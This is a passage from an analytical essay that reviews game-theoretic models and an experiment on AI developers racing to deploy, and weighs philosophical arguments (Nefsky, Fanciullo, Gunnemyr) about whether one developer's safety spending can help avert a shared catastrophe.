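For example, suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10, and the system is 50% likely to be safe. A safe system is worth 60, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is then −30 and the follower's is −50. Both expect to lose, but leading is better by 20. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the payoffs are −480 and −500, and leading is still better by 20.

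A player with no rival would choose deploying over doing nothing only if a safe system were worth more than 120 when the loss from catastrophe is 100, or more than 1,020 when the loss is 1,000. In a race, each player prefers to lead once the value passes 20. The range between these thresholds widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan calls it the "suicide region" because competition there makes players deploy at an expected loss.

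The size of the catastrophe cancels out because the formula assumes that if the player waits, its rival will deploy a system with the same chance of being safe. This makes it a case of pre-emption and leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys yet. If one player's waiting gave both more time to work on safety, the size of the catastrophe would matter again, because in this model the chance of a safe system rises with research time.

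Tan defends the comparison for a race that is already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's result also requires a valuable prize for winning. If leader and follower shared the benefits equally, no value of V would make leading worthwhile.

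In the basic version, both players' systems become safer at the same fixed rate, and neither player chooses its safety spending. When Tan lets one player believe that its system is safer than its rival's, the expected loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when that player compares leading with following. Suppose the player's system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's is 50% likely, with a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100 and the other figures as before. The player expects to lose 40 from a catastrophe if it leads and 50 if it follows, so the danger gives it a reason to lead. In this example, it would want to lead no matter how little a safe system was worth.

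He calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and warns that it speeds up the race and increases the overall danger. But if the player is right about its own system, its safety work does change the outcome, because a catastrophe is ten percentage points less likely if it deploys first than if its rival deploys first at the same moment. A rival that accepted these figures would also be more willing to wait, since by the same formula the value at which it prefers to lead would rise from 20 to 40. So the model explains why fear of a shared catastrophe may not delay deployment, but it doesn't show that making one's own system safer is useless.

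### The least careful developer sets the risk

The model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) comes closer to showing that one developer's caution is useless. Two or more players develop versions of the same technology, and each decides how tightly to restrict it. For an AI system, a restriction might limit what it can do without human approval. Looser restrictions make a player's technology more powerful and so more likely to win a prize. But beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone, and the probability of reaching that point depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

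A pure-strategy equilibrium is a set of definite choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Polborn proves that all players choose the same restrictions in every such equilibrium. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival would improve its chance of winning by loosening them slightly, and this would add no danger because the rival's looser restrictions already set the risk. It would keep loosening them until they matched the rival's, even if it cared very little about winning.

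The looseness of the shared restrictions depends on the player that values winning most, since it has the most to gain by loosening them further. In a numerical example, this player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to looseness. The risk the players take then depends on how much extra power improves a player's chance of winning. If being 10% more powerful than a single rival gives a player a 57% chance of winning, Polborn's formula gives a 7% chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium with two players. If the same advantage gives a 95% chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe is 42%. With five players, these figures fall to about 4% and 32%, because a player that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to beat all the others.

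In this model, a developer's restraint makes no difference if even one rival doesn't restrain itself. This resembles the three-of-five case, except that all five developers must invest. If each rival invests independently with probability 0.5, the chance that a developer's own investment changes the outcome is 1 in 16, compared with 6 in 16 when three are enough.

These results assume that the players choose at the same time. Complete recklessness is then always one of the equilibria, because no player gains by being careful alone. But Polborn notes that if the players moved one after another, only the safest equilibrium would remain. The first player could choose moderate restrictions, and the others, having seen that choice, would have no reason to choose looser ones.

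The model also assumes that restrictions have no downside except lost competitive advantage, and it leaves out safety research. A discovery that made a powerful system less dangerous would reduce everyone's risk at any given level of restriction. So the model gives a strong reason not to expect much from one company's stricter rules, but a much weaker reason not to fund research that others could use.

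### Commitments that rivals can believe

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) raised the concern that competition might undermine cooperation between developers, but did not model it formally. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models the pressure on each firm. In this model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

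In this model, if one company can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago news article about the research. This makes the race safer and sometimes leaves every firm better off. A public AI project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private companies.

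The commitment has to be convincing because a company that persuaded its rivals to slow down might then want to overtake them. Rivals that expected this would ignore the commitment. A safety budget that the company can quietly cut next year is therefore less likely to influence them than one that would be hard to cut.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, like Tan, find that firms may race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. This happens when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. But a firm in this model can still influence its rivals by committing to slow down, so it may affect whether a catastrophe happens even though it would be harmed by one either way.

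They also find that more competitors make the race riskier, because dividing the industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, the race is riskiest with two players. Polborn worked on both papers, and the results differ because the models represent competition differently. This is a good reason not to rely on either result alone.

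### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Firms can also hold back without a binding commitment if each can see and respond to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that continually choose how fast to improve their AI, from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed). The level of capability that society can safely handle rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. This safety threshold might represent progress in research on controlling AI, or how well institutions have prepared for it.

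There is no danger while the more capable firm's system is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the danger never falls as the system moves further past the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. Development costs nothing, and the firms don't count harm to anyone else.

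Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance only as fast as the threshold moves. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it do so.

The pattern that can last depends on the effective hazard, which measures how much the danger reduces the value of racing. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would give racing forever from the threshold the same value it actually has. The example in the table uses g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1.

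| Effective hazard | In the example | Which behaviour is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and firms can't keep to the safe pace forever |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get when both race instead of keeping to the safe pace. If the danger is below this cutoff, each firm prefers to race. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the danger is above this cutoff, a firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

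Between the cutoffs, a firm benefits from slowing down only if its rival responds by slowing down too. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms level at the threshold would each get 0.40 from pacing for every unit of current profit, and about 0.345 from racing, so both would prefer to pace. A firm with a small lead can therefore begin a lasting period of safety by slowing down until its rival catches up. But if the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets only about 0.340 and would have done better to race from the start.

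Even the failed slowdown benefits the world, because the leader delays the risk on its own while it waits at the threshold. A firm that is behind can't delay the risk this way, because the danger depends only on the most capable system. Its restraint may even do harm. Fudenberg and Koh find that the leader has less incentive to wait for a follower that slows down, so a lagging developer that sacrifices speed for safety could encourage the leader to keep racing.

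Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain when the effective hazard is between the cutoffs. Suppose each firm deploys new systems a fixed delay after developing them, and rivals can see a system only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before its rival notices, so pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.6 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to raise its capability by one. Whatever the delay, pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff and possible above the upper one.

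Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. This implies that a small developer's restraint may not matter unless its rivals can tell that it is being careful.

### How much could one lab's restraint achieve?

The models so far show that a response is possible, but not how large it would be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates its size in a scenario with three equal labs. Each lab divides its computing power among improving AI capabilities, researching safety, and serving customers. The scenario covers a dangerous "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The earlier a lab finishes this period, the more likely it is to win a commercial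 prize.

The numbers are illustrative assumptions. Gan takes four of them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a takeoff period that lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He then sets the strength of competition so that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%.

| Capability research at one lab | Capability research at its two rivals | Chance of catastrophe |
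|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| 0.06% | 0.06%, under a rule for all three | 6% |

A share of 0.06% would maximise the three labs' combined expected payoff if they all had to choose the same share. If only one lab adopts it, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about 27% of the reduction if all three adopted it. That is a large reduction, but the lab has to almost stop capability research to achieve it. Its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1% under Gan's formula.

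Most of the reduction doesn't depend on the rivals' response. Gan assumes that each lab's own development can cause the catastrophe, and that three racing labs each contribute a third of the total hazard. If the two rivals had carried on at 50%, the risk would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%. Their slowdown accounts for only the last four percentage points. This resembles the possibility Kagan mentioned, in which each careless act has its own chance of triggering the harm. In Polborn's model, by contrast, the same restraint would achieve nothing unless the rivals responded.

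Rivals could also respond to one lab's slowdown by speeding up, which would undo part of what the careful lab had achieved. Under Gan's condition, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down too only if the commercial prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, where N is the number of labs. Below that threshold, the condition implies that they would speed up. For three labs the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio in the scenario, so a very small slowdown gets no response. For five labs it is 15.

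He also finds that a voluntary agreement to adopt the 0.06% share would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This supports Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' emphasis on credible commitment. But each lab in his model must keep its research share constant throughout the takeoff period, so the model leaves out the kind of response that Fudenberg and Koh study, in which a firm slows down while its rival does and races if the rival stops slowing down.

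### Safety methods that rivals can use

A developer's safety spending can make its rivals' systems safer even if the rivals' attitude to the race doesn't change. For example, the developer might discover and publish a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems, which its rivals could then adopt.

None of these models represents a discovery spreading from one lab to another, but Gan calculates what would happen if safety research became more productive at every lab. If it produced 25% more knowledge and the labs kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, however, the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. In the cases with more productive research, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

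Even after that loss, the benefit can be large. If safety research became 50% more productive at every lab, the risk would fall to 59%, almost as low as when one lab practically stops capability research. If its productivity doubled, the risk would fall to 44%. One company's research would have to be remarkably successful to raise productivity that much across the industry. But by publishing a useful method, a company might reduce the risk and keep its chance of winning, which it would almost entirely lose if it nearly stopped capability research.

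Rivals also have to be willing to use the method. A lab that devotes only 5% of its computing power to safety might not use a technique that needs a great deal of computing. If every lab had to devote 25% to safety, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall to about 54%, even though the labs would put all their remaining computing power into capability research. But that result depends on a requirement that applies to every lab, and a developer that publishes a method can't make its rivals use it.

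Faster progress on safety could also help firms restrain themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at speed g without anyone paying for it, but raising g in the equations can change what the firms do. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.45, and α and β are 2 and 1 as before. When g is 0.5, the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so the firms race. When g is 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. The effect is weaker if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, because racing then remains possible for some levels of danger, however fast safety improves.

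A developer whose research speeds up the whole field's safety work might therefore make powerful systems less dangerous and also make it easier for its rivals to hold back. But Gan's results suggest that those rivals may instead use some of the extra safety to go faster.

### How people behave in a simple race

Formal models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually choose. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment, and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice.

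A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps. An Unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned from the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

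The two main predictions failed. Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, also did not predict their choices. Players did choose Unsafe significantly more often when the maximum risk was 10%, in a version the researchers added later.

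The results most relevant to one developer's influence come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. In a regression on 2,888 choices by 338 players, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after the opponent chose Safe would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after the opponent chose Unsafe. This is what one would expect if restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other.

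The association was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057) when Fernández Domingos and Han used the type of model they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. They also warn against treating the association as causal, because both players' choices depend on everything that has happened earlier in the race.

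The evidence about falling behind is even weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were further ahead choosing Unsafe more often.

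The experiment also didn't include a shared catastrophe, because an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. Players therefore had no reason to restrain themselves to protect everyone. The results offer some support for the idea that competitors respond to each other's caution, but companies might behave differently when a rival's carelessness could destroy them too.

### When it really makes no difference

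A developer's safety spending doesn't affect whether a catastrophe happens if its rivals create the risk by themselves, gain no usable safety methods from the spending, can't observe it, and wouldn't respond to it if they could.

Whether rivals create the risk by themselves depends on how the danger arises, and the models disagree about this.

| Model | Whose choices set the danger | Who has no direct effect on it |
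|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | The team that wins | A team with no chance of winning |
| Tan | The player that deploys first | A player certain to deploy second |
| Polborn | The player with the loosest restrictions | A player with tighter restrictions than a rival |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The firm with the most capable system | A firm that is behind |
| Gan | Every lab | Nobody |

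In most of these models, a small, careful company well behind its competitors has no direct effect on the outcome. The leading company usually does, so it has the weakest grounds for saying its own caution is pointless.

A developer whose spending has no direct effect may still influence its rivals. In the dominant-rival case, the small developer's one unit can't directly change the outcome, because the rival gives either 100 units or none. But suppose the rival is 50% likely to give 100 units, and seeing the small developer invest would raise this to 51%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall by one percentage point. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000, as in the earlier example with five developers, the investment would avert an expected loss of 100, which is enough to justify a cost of 100.

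Secrecy prevents this only if it is complete. Rivals may never see a company's safety budget, but they can notice that the company has delayed a product or hired a large safety team. They may misread these signs, though, for example by assuming that technical problems caused the delay.

Unless it influenced the rival's choice, a new safety method would help in the dominant-rival case only if it changed the result of one of the rival's two choices. If it reduced the total effort needed from 90 units to 50, the rival's 100 units would still be enough and the small developer's one unit still wouldn't be, so neither result would change. But if the method also made safety work cheaper for the rival, the rival might give 100 units instead of none.

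If any of these conditions fails, the spending may change the outcome, for better or worse. Rivals may speed up when a competitor slows down, or use a better safety method as a reason to take more risks elsewhere. A developer that rejects the excuse that its spending makes no difference still has to consider how its rivals are likely to respond.

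## Can an act help without changing the outcome?

In the dominant-rival case, the small developer has no chance of preventing the catastrophe, so the expected-value answer gives it no reason to spend its one unit on safety. That answer assumes that an act can help towards an outcome only if it might make a difference to it. Nefsky rejects this assumption. She thinks an act that makes no difference can still help, and that we have a reason to do it because it could help. She first developed the idea in her doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, *The Morality of Collective Harm*. Her critics mostly discuss the version in her 2017 paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*.

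Nefsky thinks people already reason this way when they vote. Writing before the 2016 US presidential election, she imagined people voting for Hillary Clinton because a vote would help Clinton win, if only slightly. She doubts that such voters imagine their own ballot breaking a tie. If a friend tells one of them that a single vote almost certainly won't decide the result, the voter will probably give another reason, such as civic duty. Nefsky thinks the voter's first reason was right. But she is guessing at what voters have in mind, and a common thought can still be confused, so her case depends largely on whether she can say what helping is.

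### The conditions for helping

On Nefsky's account, an act can help only if it could be part of what causes the outcome. This is a weaker requirement than making a difference. When a candidate wins by 10,000 votes, each vote for her is part of what made her win, although she would have won without any one of them.

Some causes are useless, however, so Nefsky adds a second condition. When someone acts, it must be possible that the outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in that way. An act that meets both conditions is not superfluous, so it could help.

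Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, separates the account into four conditions, all of which must hold when the agent acts:

- The act could be part of what causes the outcome.
- The outcome might occur.
- The outcome might not occur.
- It might fail to occur at least partly because there are too few acts of this kind.

All four hold in Drops of Water. A pint could be part of what relieves the men's thirst. They may or may not get relief, and if they don't, a shortage of pints may be the reason. Once the cart is full, relief is certain, so another pint can't help.

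"Might" here refers to what people should treat as a live possibility when deciding what to do. Nefsky doesn't offer a full theory of these possibilities, but she holds that more than one outcome can be possible in this sense even if the laws of nature fix everything that will happen. Otherwise, only one outcome would be possible in such a world, and no act could ever help.

### Causes that do nothing useful

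In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo retells Nefsky's example of a superfluous cause. A driver parks at a meter that already has enough money in it until six o'clock. She knows parking is free after six but adds more money anyway. When the police come by, the meter shows a time later than six, so they don't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the reason she wasn't ticketed, since they produced the time the police saw, but they did nothing useful.

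The driver could still get a ticket for parking over the line or too far from the kerb. So when she adds her coins, it is uncertain whether she will avoid a ticket, but the coins don't help because she is in no danger of getting one for lack of money. This is why Nefsky asks whether the outcome might fail to come about for lack of such acts, and not only whether it might fail to come about.

In a chapter they wrote together, Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg doubt that the coins are a cause at all. They think Nefsky assumes that if one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. Many philosophers believe this principle fails in cases like the parking meter.

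Asker has an example that avoids this dispute. Passengers on a sinking ship are bailing out water with buckets. The ship has infallible pumps that will start automatically just before it is too late. If the passengers bail fast enough, the pumps never start, and each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat. But the ship would have stayed afloat without the bailing, so the bailing was superfluous. Developers' safety spending would be superfluous in the same way if a government had a perfect defence that would switch on whenever the developers fell short.

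Even a very large causal share can be superfluous. In another of Nefsky's examples, ten thousand people have filled the water cart when someone arrives with ten thousand more pints and forces them in with a power hose. Most of the water the men drink comes from the hose. The newcomer has played a bigger part in relieving their thirst than any of the ten thousand, but the men would have had enough to drink without her.

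An act that meets Nefsky's conditions could help, but whether it did help depends on what happens afterwards. If only a handful of altruists pour in their pints, the men stay thirsty and nobody has helped to relieve them. On Nefsky's account, each of those altruists still had a reason to pour, because the pint could have helped. She adds that each pint makes progress even if relief never comes, because it brings each man one drop closer to relief.

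### Helping in the three-of-five case

While all five developers in the three-of-five case are undecided, each could help by investing, because its investment could be part of what averts catastrophe. If catastrophe comes, it will be because too few developers invested. Whether a developer's investment does help depends on what its four rivals do.

| Rivals that invest | Result if this developer invests too | Does its investment make a difference? | Does it help? |
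|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Catastrophe | No | No |
| 2 | Catastrophe averted | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or 4 | Catastrophe averted | No | Yes |

Nefsky adds something to the expected-value answer in the last row, where all five developers invest. No single developer's investment changes the outcome, but she can say that each one helped. This fits Parfit's case in which five people save the trapped miners when four would have been enough.

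Suppose that three rivals have irrevocably skimped before this developer decides. At most two developers can still invest, so catastrophe is certain. The developer has no objective helping reason to invest, because its investment can't help cause an outcome that is no longer possible. If it hasn't heard what its rivals did, it still has a subjective reason, because as far as it knows its investment could help. If only two rivals have skimped and the other two are undecided, catastrophe can still be avoided, but only if all three remaining developers invest.

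The developer also loses its helping reason once three rivals have irrevocably invested. Safety is then certain, and a fourth investment is as superfluous as bailing out a ship whose pumps cannot fail. So an investment can help if the developer makes it on Monday, while its rivals are undecided, but be superfluous on Friday, after three of them have paid, even though the final total is the same. Most people would make a similar judgment about Parfit's latecomer, who reaches the cart when it is already full.

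### How strong is the reason?

Nefsky names three things that affect the strength of a helping reason:

- how good or bad the outcome is
- how large a causal contribution the act could make
- how far the outcome is "up in the air", meaning how close its chances are to fifty-fifty

In the three-of-five case, the catastrophe would be enormous, and each developer could supply between a fifth and a third of the investment that averts it. If every developer is equally likely to invest or skimp, the chance of averting it is exactly one half, and the reason to invest is about as strong as it can be. That reason gets weaker as the developers become more likely to skimp, and Asker argues that in many real cases it becomes too weak to matter.

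Nefsky thinks it plausible that the chances matter in this way, but says the point needs more discussion. The chances can move away from fifty-fifty for different reasons. In Drops of Water, relief might be unlikely because hardly anyone else will donate, or almost certain because a reliable rescue mission is on its way. In both cases a pint probably won't help, so it makes sense that there is less reason to pour it.

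Asker is less sure about a case where relief is almost certain because so many people are likely to donate. A pint that someone pours before the outcome is settled will then almost certainly be part of what relieves the men. She suggests that the reason to pour it should, if anything, be stronger.

In the three-of-five case, if each rival is 99% likely to invest, a developer that invests has a more than 99.999% chance of helping to avert catastrophe but only about a 0.06% chance of making a difference, which is too small to justify the cost in the earlier expected-value calculation. If the reason to invest grew with the chance of helping, it would be nearly at its strongest when the money was almost certain to be unnecessary. Nefsky's own version avoids this because it depends on the outcome being up in the air, and an almost certain outcome hardly is. But this also brings her account closer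 to the expected-value answer, which treats near-certain safety and near-certain catastrophe alike.

### Fanciullo's mechanisms

Fanciullo argues that plainly pointless acts can meet Nefsky's conditions. In his case One Mechanism, a single altruist stands by the cart with her pint. A mechanism replaces the other altruists and will release either 9,999 pints or none. She is exactly as confident that it will release the water as she was, in Drops of Water, that enough others would pour.

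He expects most people to agree that she has no reason to pour. If the mechanism releases its water, nobody will notice one more pint. If it doesn't, her pint alone will relieve nobody. But Nefsky's conditions still seem to hold. The men might get relief or might not, and if they don't, the cause will be a lack of water in the cart.

Nefsky's supporters could reply that a mechanism doesn't act. Her account requires that the outcome might fail for lack of *acts* of adding water. In One Mechanism, only the altruist can perform such an act, and everything else depends on whether a machine opens. The altruist's pint therefore fails the test, and the account gives the right verdict after all.

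Fanciullo grants that this reply has some force, and answers it with a case called 9,999 Mechanisms, in which a separate machine replaces each of the missing altruists and will release either one pint or none. Each machine is as likely to release its pint as the altruist it replaces was to pour. The reply implies that the remaining altruist has a good reason to pour in Drops of Water but no reason in 9,999 Mechanisms. Fanciullo finds this hard to believe, because the altruist's pint would do the same thing in both cases, with the same odds of success. The only difference is whether the other 9,999 pints depend on altruists or machines.

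His third case, Raised Stakes, makes the reply look worse. Everyone on earth except the altruist is in the desert and will die without enough water. There is an extra pint for every extra person, and she and the machines have equal shares of the supply. If the reply is right, she has no helping reason to pour simply because the other contributors are machines, even though humanity's survival depends on how much water reaches the cart.

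So Nefsky seems to face a choice. If machines count, the altruist has a reason to pour in One Mechanism, where pouring looks useless. If they don't, she has no reason to pour in Raised Stakes. Fanciullo thinks it more plausible that she has a reason in both Drops of Water and Raised Stakes, or in neither, than that the difference between people and machines could matter so much.

He supports this with a smaller example. Two people each need slightly more than half a pint, and the altruist and one other contributor have a pint each. It doesn't seem to matter to her whether the other contributor is a person or a machine, only how likely it is to contribute. That is true, but both pints are needed here, so hers will make a difference if the other one arrives. A defender of Nefsky could answer this example more easily than Raised Stakes, by agreeing that machines and people are interchangeable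 when an act might make a difference but denying that they are when it can only help.

### Slips on Water and conditional intentions

Fanciullo also has an argument for readers who feel there is less reason to pour when the other contributors are machines. In Slips on Water, the other people by the cart don't care about the thirsty men and don't intend to give up their pints. But the floor is very slippery, and there is a good chance that each person who steps up to refuse will fall and spill his water into the cart. The cart is as likely to receive enough water this way as it was in Drops of Water.

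Fanciullo counts these slips as unintentional acts of adding water. If they are, Nefsky's conditions hold, and the one willing altruist has the same reason to pour as before. Fanciullo finds this conclusion less plausible here than in Drops of Water and about as plausible as in 9,999 Mechanisms. Yet Nefsky's account, with the reply about machines added, gives opposite verdicts on this case and 9,999 Mechanisms.

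Nefsky could require that the other contributions would be *intentional* acts, which would rule out the slips. Fanciullo thinks this gives the right verdict without explaining it, because it doesn't say why other people's intentions should affect whether one's own pint is useful. A defender might instead deny that losing one's footing is an act of adding water. The account would then treat Slips on Water like the case with the machines, but the defender would still have to explain why it matters so much whether water arrives through an act.

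Fanciullo's own explanation, which he develops in a second paper, *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, is about willingness to cooperate. He argues that each altruist should intend to pour if, and only if, she believes that enough particular others have the same intention. Machines can't form intentions, and the people on the slippery floor are unwilling to. In those cases the condition can't be met, so an altruist with this intention wouldn't pour.

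If enough altruists form this intention and know about one another, each makes a difference. Suppose three developers in the three-of-five case could see each other's plans, and each intended to invest only if the other two did. If one dropped out, the other two would too, and catastrophe would follow. So each would have an ordinary reason to invest, because its investment would decide the outcome.

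Fanciullo argues that people ought to form such intentions. They should want the men's suffering to end more than they want to keep a pint of water. They should therefore prefer a situation in which their own act settles whether the suffering ends to one in which that act changes nothing. They can get into that situation only by forming the conditional intention, so they should form it.

This has a drawback in groups that are larger than they need to be. Fanciullo wants the intentions to interlock so that if one person drops out, all the others do too. If all five developers made their investments depend on one another in this way, each would gain a reason to invest, but the industry would lose its margin of safety. A single withdrawal would lead to catastrophe, even though the other four investments would have been more than enough to prevent it.

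The proposal also depends on what people know about each other. Fanciullo thinks that if the altruists had no contact, nobody would seem very blameworthy for keeping her pint. He also doesn't think the last altruist has to pour once she knows the cart holds enough, since her intention can no longer affect whether the men get relief. In real cases, where other people's attitudes are hard to see, he suggests we may also have to announce our intentions, encourage others to form them, or protest against those who won't.

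### When the other contributor is a company

The dominant-rival case has the same structure as One Mechanism, with the small developer in place of the altruist and the large rival in place of the mechanism. But the rival is a company, and a company can act. Its directors can decide to pay for safety in order to avert a catastrophe. Nefsky's supporters therefore can't dismiss this case on the ground that machines don't act. While the rival is undecided, catastrophe might come, and if it does, the cause will be a lack of acts of investing in safety. So the small developer's unit seems to meet the condition as well as any pint in Drops of Water does.

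If the small developer's spending can help without changing the outcome, its reason to spend need not be negligible. The outcome could hardly matter more, and if the rival is equally likely to give 100 units or none, the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. The reason is weakened only by the size of the contribution, since the small developer would supply at most one unit in 101. Yet that unit is no more useful than the pint in One Mechanism.

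The dominant-rival case also raises a question about Fanciullo's diagnosis. He considers whether the pint in One Mechanism seems pointless because the only other contributor's share is so much larger. He rejects this explanation because pouring seems almost as pointless to him in 9,999 Mechanisms, where the shares are equal. (His earlier paper put 9,999 Mechanisms much closer to Drops of Water, so his intuitions about the case may not be very stable.) In the dominant-rival case, the shares are as unequal as in One Mechanism, but both contributors are agents. If the small developer's unit still seems useless, the inequality must be enough to make it seem so, whether or not machines also have that effect.

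Conditional intentions don't change this. In Fanciullo's argument, people should form them to make their own acts decisive, but the rival's act is already decisive. The rival should give its 100 units without waiting for the small developer. If it refused to pay unless the small developer paid first, the small developer's single unit would become necessary. But the rival would then be willing to let a catastrophe happen over one unit that isn't otherwise needed. It would also be responding to the small developer, which the case rules out.

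### What could a defender of Nefsky answer?

Nefsky could say that her account was never meant for such a case, since she offers it as a solution for collective impact cases and here the rival's choice alone settles the outcome. She discusses a similar situation in Vending Machine, part of her argument against the view that merely taking part in a group effort gives a reason to act. Two lost hikers are starving next to a machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill, and a third has only a quarter. The bills will buy one, two or three bars, depending on who pays, and adding the quarter never buys another. Nefsky calls the quarter entirely useless for helping the hikers, whatever the other two do.

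Nefsky would presumably say the same about the small developer's unit, but it isn't obvious that her conditions allow her to. Until the others pay, the hikers may go hungry because too little money has gone into the machine, and the quarter adds to that money. In the same article, she leaves open exactly what stops a contribution from being superfluous. Her verdict on the quarter is surely right, but the 2017 conditions need some addition to explain it.

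Nefsky's conditions could also include a rule about how to describe the act. Gunnemyr imagines that one altruist's pint holds sand instead of water. Her act meets Nefsky's conditions if the relevant kind of act is "pouring in a pint", but not if it is "pouring in a pint of water". He reports that Nefsky recommends the more specific description when two descriptions lead to different verdicts. For the small developer, that would be "giving one unit" instead of "investing in safety". Catastrophe can't come from a lack of one-unit gifts, because only one developer makes them and its gift is never enough to matter. So the small developer would have no helping reason, and neither would the altruist in One Mechanism.

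Gunnemyr shows that this rule fails elsewhere. The owner of an old steam car that burns fossil fuel has the same climate reason as any other driver to leave it at home. But if the act is described as "driving a fossil-fuelled steam car", there are too few such acts to affect the climate, and the reason disappears. The rule also needs a limit on how specific a description can be. A pint in Drops of Water is also "a pint from the altruist who arrived 4,312th", and the men will never stay thirsty for lack of that one pint. If a description fits only one possible act, Nefsky's test becomes the question of whether that act might make a difference, which is the question she wanted to avoid.

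Gunnemyr's remedy is to choose whichever description picks out the acts that contribute to the outcome, but he points out that this requires already knowing what it is to contribute.

A defender might do better to deny that the small developer's unit could be part of what prevents catastrophe. One well-known test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the result. When four developers invest in the three-of-five case, each belongs to a group of three that was just enough, so each is a cause. In the dominant-rival case, the rival's 100 units are enough alone. No set of conditions that includes them needs the extra unit, and without them the unit achieves nothing. The test therefore implies that a developer can help in the three-of-five case but the small developer cannot in the dominant-rival case, which seems right.

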